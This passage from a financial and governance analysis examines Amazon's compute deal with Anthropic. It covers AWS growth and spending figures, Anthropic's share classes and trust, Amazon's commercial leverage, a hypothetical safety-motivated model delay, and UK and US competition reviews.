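In the boldest published forecast, Wells Fargo's analysts expected Anthropic to bring AWS $115 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2028, according to AllMind's *Wall Street view*. That is more than the $100 billion minimum Anthropic committed to over ten years. The payment table in Anthropic's filing later showed only about $79 billion due between October 2026 and the end of 2028 under long-term contracts with all its main suppliers. For Wells Fargo to be right, Anthropic would have to buy far more than it has promised, unless the bank also counted what AWS customers pay for Claude.

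Other estimates are harder to check. AllMind's *Roth/MKM reiterates Buy on Amazon stock, keeps $285 target* cites $12 billion to $14 billion of added annual revenue from new AWS capacity by the end of 2026. If all of that revenue came from the gigawatt promised to Anthropic, the price of that gigawatt would be about twice what OpenAI's contract implies, so the estimate probably included other customers.

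Citi forecast that AWS would grow 37% in 2027, according to AllMind's *What Wall Street is saying about Amazon's deepening ties with Anthropic*. That now looks low beside Jassy's October forecast of more than 40%. Analysts set price targets of up to $325 for Amazon's shares, about 31% above the price before the announcement.

### Growth and spending since the deal

AWS's growth rate has risen in every quarter since the deal, but it was already rising before then. The first growth figure in the table comes from Constellation Research's *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*. The rest of the table comes from Amazon's results and cash flow statements, and some quarterly amounts were calculated by subtraction.

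| Quarter | AWS growth from a year earlier | Amazon's capital spending | Free cash flow over the previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 20% | $34.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 24% | $38.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 28% | $43.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 37% | $53.1 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 39% | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion |

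Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion in July. It had spent about $172 billion by the end of September, which leaves $48 billion for the last quarter. Amazon will have to slow its spending sharply or exceed the plan. It expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

Free cash flow doesn't count purchases of other companies' stock, so the figures leave out some of the cost of Amazon's AI strategy. Amazon paid Anthropic $10 billion in the first half of 2026, and it owed OpenAI its first $15 billion by the end of March. To help cover its spending, Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in that half-year, up from $0.7 billion a year earlier. It can afford this borrowing, since it paid $1.7 billion in interest over the twelve months to June, about 1% of the cash its operations generated.

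When Amazon published its third-quarter results on October 29, its shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading, a much larger move than in April. AWS had done slightly better than analysts expected, but Bishop reported that Amazon's earnings of $1.89 a share missed their estimates, and D'Innocenzio cited worries about the cash Amazon was using. AI spending was only one possible cause of the fall, because Amazon had also given a cautious holiday sales forecast and weak results from Alphabet had unsettled investors the day before.

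### The case that the spending is paying off

Jassy has responded to worries about cash by saying that AWS pays for land, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before customers start paying for them. Suppose Amazon spends $10 billion on a data center this year and earns $3 billion in cash from it in each of the next five years, for a total profit of $5 billion. If it builds one such data center every year, its free cash flow turns positive in the fifth year. If it doubles the number it builds each year, the deficit grows from $10 billion in the first year to $17 billion in the second and $31 billion in the third, even though every data center is profitable. Negative free cash flow during rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that the investment is bad, but it isn't evidence that the investment is good, since a company building data centers that nobody wanted would also have a deficit.

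AWS's profit is a better test. Amazon (2026) reported AWS operating income of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.4 billion a year earlier. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35% to 39%. The increase in profit comes to $25.6 billion a year, or 20% of the $128 billion that Amazon as a whole spent on capital projects in 2025. This is a crude measure of return, because some of the money went to warehouses and some of the profit came from older data centers, but 20% would be a very good result.

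That return will be harder to repeat on the $220 billion of spending in 2026. If AWS grows 40% over the next year, as Jassy expects, and keeps its margin, its annual operating income will rise by about $28 billion, or 13% of the 2026 spending. Some of the 2026 capacity will not earn anything until 2028, so the final return could be higher.

Amazon's margins may also narrow. The company spreads the cost of chips over five or six years and of buildings over 30 or more, so most of this year's spending has yet to reduce its profit. In the first half of 2026 it spent $98 billion on property and equipment but recorded only $39 billion of depreciation and similar costs. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026), in *Amazon postQ*, thought the second-quarter results strengthened the case for investing in AWS but also drew attention to the rising cost of the build-out.

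### The case that AWS relies too much on two customers

AWS's backlog was $200 billion in September 2025 and $364 billion in March 2026. Jassy told analysts that the March figure did not include Anthropic's new commitment and was "not just one customer or two customers", according to MarketBeat. The backlog reached $578 billion by the end of September 2026. Anthropic's $110 billion would be about 19% of that, or less if Anthropic had already spent some of it.

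OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for most of the growth in AWS's backlog, though Jassy was right that it includes other customers. OpenAI's two agreements and Anthropic's minimum commitment add up to about $248 billion, or two thirds of the $378 billion increase over the year. The two companies' share of all new contracts was smaller, because AWS also signed many contracts that replaced backlog it had converted to revenue during the year.

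The dependence is greatest for Trainium. AWS has millions of customers, and demand for Graviton is broad. Two large customers asked to rent all of AWS's 2026 Graviton capacity, and Meta has signed a multibillion-dollar deal for Graviton5, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*. But the other Trainium customers that Amazon named in July were mostly start-ups, along with Uber and Pinterest, and none of them is likely to need gigawatts of capacity.

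If either Anthropic or OpenAI bought only its committed minimum, Amazon could probably rent the spare chips to the other while computing power remained scarce. If both cut back at once, Amazon would find it much harder to make up the loss, though their minimum payments would cover part of it as long as they could still pay.

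## How much influence Amazon has over Anthropic

Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the November share offering, but it has no vote on ordinary company matters and elects no directors. Anthropic's co-founders control the general stockholder vote, and a trust elects most of the board. Amazon has more leverage because it supplies chips and sells Claude, but using that leverage aggressively would damage an investment worth far more to Amazon than the cloud contract.

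### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
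| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The co-founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in total. Amazon owns more, about 1.94 billion, but all of its shares are Class N. Even if every Class N share could vote like a Class A share, Amazon would have 14.6% of the 49.9%, or about 7.3% of the general vote.

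The founders' single Class F share can decide any general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. It disappears once fewer than three founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. In either case, public stockholders would gain power but Amazon wouldn't.

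The Trust could at first elect one of five directors, a number that would later rise to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its trustees choose their successors by majority vote for renewable one-year terms. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other members include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. Anthropic's main argument that its investors do not control it is that the Trust is an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees", as its S-1 describes it.

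Investors may once have had a way around the Trust. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that pointed to a termination power held by a supermajority of Anthropic's investors. The blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter and presumed it was in the Trust's own agreement, which was still private. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that after the offering, the founders and employees together, a group that excludes Amazon, can overrule the Trust.

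Amazon keeps the votes that the law gives every class of stock. For example, Delaware generally lets a class vote on a charter change that would make its own rights worse. Amazon could therefore help block such a change to Class N shares, but it could not use that vote to choose directors or decide when Claude models are released.

### What rights Amazon has besides votes

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), examined the partnership in 2024 and gave the most detailed public account of Amazon's other rights. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) records that Amazon could consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, and could raise its concerns about them with the company.

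These rights let Amazon give its views but not make decisions. The CMA did not name a board seat, observer or veto for Amazon, but it redacted some of what Anthropic had agreed to, including one whole category of rights. Investors in private companies often lose such special rights when the company goes public. Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement with its S-1, but public reports have not established which of Amazon's 2024 rights survive.

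Amazon can also go to court. Under Delaware law, anyone who owns at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. The case would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal interest in the outcome.

FTC staff found that the partnership agreements they studied left open the possibility of a full acquisition later. Anthropic's founders now hold 50.1% of the vote, so they can block one.

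### Amazon's leverage in business

Suppliers' contracts can give them more influence than votes do. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that these contracts determine when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. He adds that suppliers having these rights does not show that any of them has used the rights to apply pressure.

Amazon's greatest influence over Anthropic probably comes from its control over chips beyond those it has promised. Amazon must deliver the contracted capacity, and Anthropic can leave if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. But when Anthropic needs extra chips quickly, as it did throughout 2026, Amazon can choose whether to supply them and what to charge. It could also put OpenAI's needs or its own first, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. Anthropic could turn to Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, but the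 alternatives are expensive. It paid a large premium for short-term capacity in the third quarter.

Amazon also controls much of the timing of its remaining $15 billion investment, because the money depends on how much capacity Amazon has delivered. Amazon could delay the payments or let the arrangement expire in 2029 by delivering capacity slowly. This gives it much less influence now than before the share offering. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion of the money raised. Together with what Anthropic held at the end of September, that comes to roughly $249 billion before fourth-quarter spending, and $15 billion is 6% of that.

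Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock, so it could promote other companies' models there or ask for a larger cut of Claude sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The share was 48% in the first half, so it must have been about 40% in the third quarter. Anthropic still depends heavily on these marketplaces, but its direct sales grew faster than its marketplace sales that quarter.

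As an investor, Amazon could threaten to sell its shares. It holds about twice as many as the whole public offering included, so a hurried sale would push the price down. That would hurt employees who are paid partly in stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Amazon's nonvoting shares would also become voting shares when unaffiliated buyers acquired them. But Amazon itself would lose the most, so the threat would not be very believable.

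Amazon also competes with Anthropic by developing its own models, including Ergo. The Amazon chip designers who work with Anthropic on Trainium are in the same organization as Amazon's model developers. What the designers learn about how Claude runs could help those developers, unless the companies' agreements and internal barriers prevent the designers from sharing it.

Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its prospectus, writing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

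Anthropic also has leverage over Amazon. It is the largest known user of Trainium and accounts for up to a fifth of AWS's backlog. At the offering price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $29 billion, far more than the average minimum Anthropic has committed to spend at AWS each year. Withholding chips from Anthropic would therefore be costly for Amazon.

The clearest case of Amazon affecting Anthropic's business was the halt to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which followed a report by Amazon researchers. There is no sign that Amazon made the report to gain an advantage, and it could not sell Fable 5 during the halt either. But the episode shows how much a partner that tests Claude closely can affect Anthropic without using a vote or a contract term.

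### If Anthropic delayed a model for safety

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when safety and commercial pressure conflict. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new model, finds that it gives too much help with cyberattacks, and holds it back for six months. Some customers move to a rival, and revenue is 20% lower than it was in the third quarter of 2026. If costs stay the same, each quarter would look like this:

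| | Actual third quarter of 2026 | With 20% less revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating expenses | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $4.0 billion |

Over six months, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion, or roughly 3% of its cash and short-term investments after the offering. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic would owe cloud companies less in sales fees. It could afford the delay without asking Amazon for anything.

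The main agreements would affect the decision in different ways:

| Agreement | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|
| AWS minimum | Anthropic still owes at least $110 billion by April 2036 and cannot leave because sales are weak |
| Amazon's remaining $15 billion | No direct effect, because the money depends on delivered capacity |
| Google's remaining $10 billion | Google could postpone money that depends on revenue targets |
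| Supply of Claude to Bedrock | Anthropic has promised AWS customers its future models, but no release deadline is public |
| SpaceX capacity | Anthropic could cancel on 90 days' notice to save money |

If the AWS minimum applies only to the ten-year total, Anthropic could use AWS less during the delay and catch up later. Withholding the model from everyone probably wouldn't conflict with the Bedrock promise, but selling it directly while keeping it off AWS might.

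On these terms, a safety delay would affect Google's investment more than Amazon's. Amazon's contract would constrain Anthropic less directly, as part of about $900 billion in compute commitments that Anthropic can meet only if its revenue grows several times over. Anthropic can afford a six-month delay, but it might not be able to afford a policy of repeatedly holding back its best model. Whoever decides whether to delay a release has to take that into account, even if Amazon never mentions it.

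Amazon would have reason to argue for an early release, since it profits from Claude sales and from a higher Anthropic share price. It could make that argument to Anthropic's managers if it still has the right to advise them. The managers and the board would still make the decision, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may accept lower profits to serve its public purpose. Amazon agreed to the April investment even though Anthropic was already restricting access to Claude Mythos.

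The same delay would have been much riskier in early 2025, when Anthropic's compute costs were about double its revenue. It would soon have needed more money from investors, including Amazon. Anthropic's cash now protects its independence at least as well as Amazon's lack of votes does.

Formal control can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its cloud supplier, had no vote on that board, but it had offered jobs to Altman and his staff. Amazon could make a similar offer in a crisis at Anthropic, but it would matter only if many of Anthropic's employees already sided with whoever wanted to release the model.

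Mowshowitz is more worried about Anthropic's own intentions. He thinks the company played down in its S-1 both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow down unless the whole industry does, because it says it would lose to its rivals. If he is right, competition with OpenAI and Google does more to discourage a long delay than anything in Amazon's contracts.

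### How competition authorities have treated the partnership

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided on September 27, 2024 that it could not refer Amazon's partnership with Anthropic for an in-depth merger investigation. British law allowed such a referral only if the two businesses had "ceased to be distinct" and were large enough in the UK. Businesses can cease to be distinct without one buying a majority of the other, if one gains "material influence" over the other's commercial policy.

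The CMA never decided whether Amazon had that influence, because the partnership did not meet the legal thresholds for review. Anthropic's annual UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25% or more. Computing's *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic* made the outcome sound more favorable than it was, since even Amazon's spokesperson welcomed a decision about "lack of jurisdiction". In November 2024, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* likewise found that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation.

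The CMA's reasoning about influence may matter more in future than its decision. It wrote that a contract for computing power can give a supplier material influence if the customer becomes dependent on it, and that rights to consult and advise can contribute to that influence. Amazon has consistently denied having such influence.

Anthropic would no longer be too small for the CMA to review the relationship. The UK turnover threshold rose to £100 million in 2025, but Anthropic would pass it if about 0.4% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 came from Britain. A new review based on 2026 sales would therefore probably have to settle the question of Amazon's influence, which the CMA left open. The CMA would also need a recent change in the relationship, because it normally has four months to act after a deal becomes known.

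In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they wrote that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. The report uses information from the companies through September 2024 and public information through January 2025, so it includes Amazon's second $4 billion investment but not the 2026 deal.

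*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, supported the report only in part. Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later. By August 2025, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

### Lock-in, sensitive information and rivals' access to chips

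The FTC staff were concerned that partnerships like this one could make it hard for an AI developer to change cloud companies, because of its contracts and the work needed to move its software. Anthropic replies that it uses several suppliers, and this argument has become stronger since 2024 because the AWS minimum is only about 12% of its compute commitments. But using several suppliers does not release Anthropic from its commitment to any one of them, so it would still owe Amazon the $110 billion even if it placed its next order elsewhere.

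The concern about sensitive information is harder to answer, because nonvoting shares don't stop Amazon from learning about Anthropic through their working relationship. The staff found that cloud companies could get access to their partners' finances, development methods, chip plans and customer usage, and might use what they learned to build competing products. Through Bedrock, for example, AWS can see which customers buy Claude and how much they use it. Confidentiality terms may limit how Amazon uses this information, but outsiders would find a breach very difficult to detect.

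The staff also worried that a cloud company might limit other developers' access to computing power. OpenAI has also reserved Trainium capacity, so Amazon has not kept its chips for Anthropic alone. But most of AWS's capacity is booked until late 2027, so a smaller developer could end up without enough chips even if Amazon never refused to serve it.

Amazon told The Register in 2024 that its investment was "helping to spur entry and competition in generative AI", as Computing reported. That was a good argument at the time, because Anthropic was small and needed billions of dollars to challenge OpenAI and Google, and Amazon provided the money without taking voting rights or exclusive rights to Claude. Anthropic has since become a company that new challengers would have to compete with for customers and chips, so the argument is a much weaker justification for the 2026 deal.
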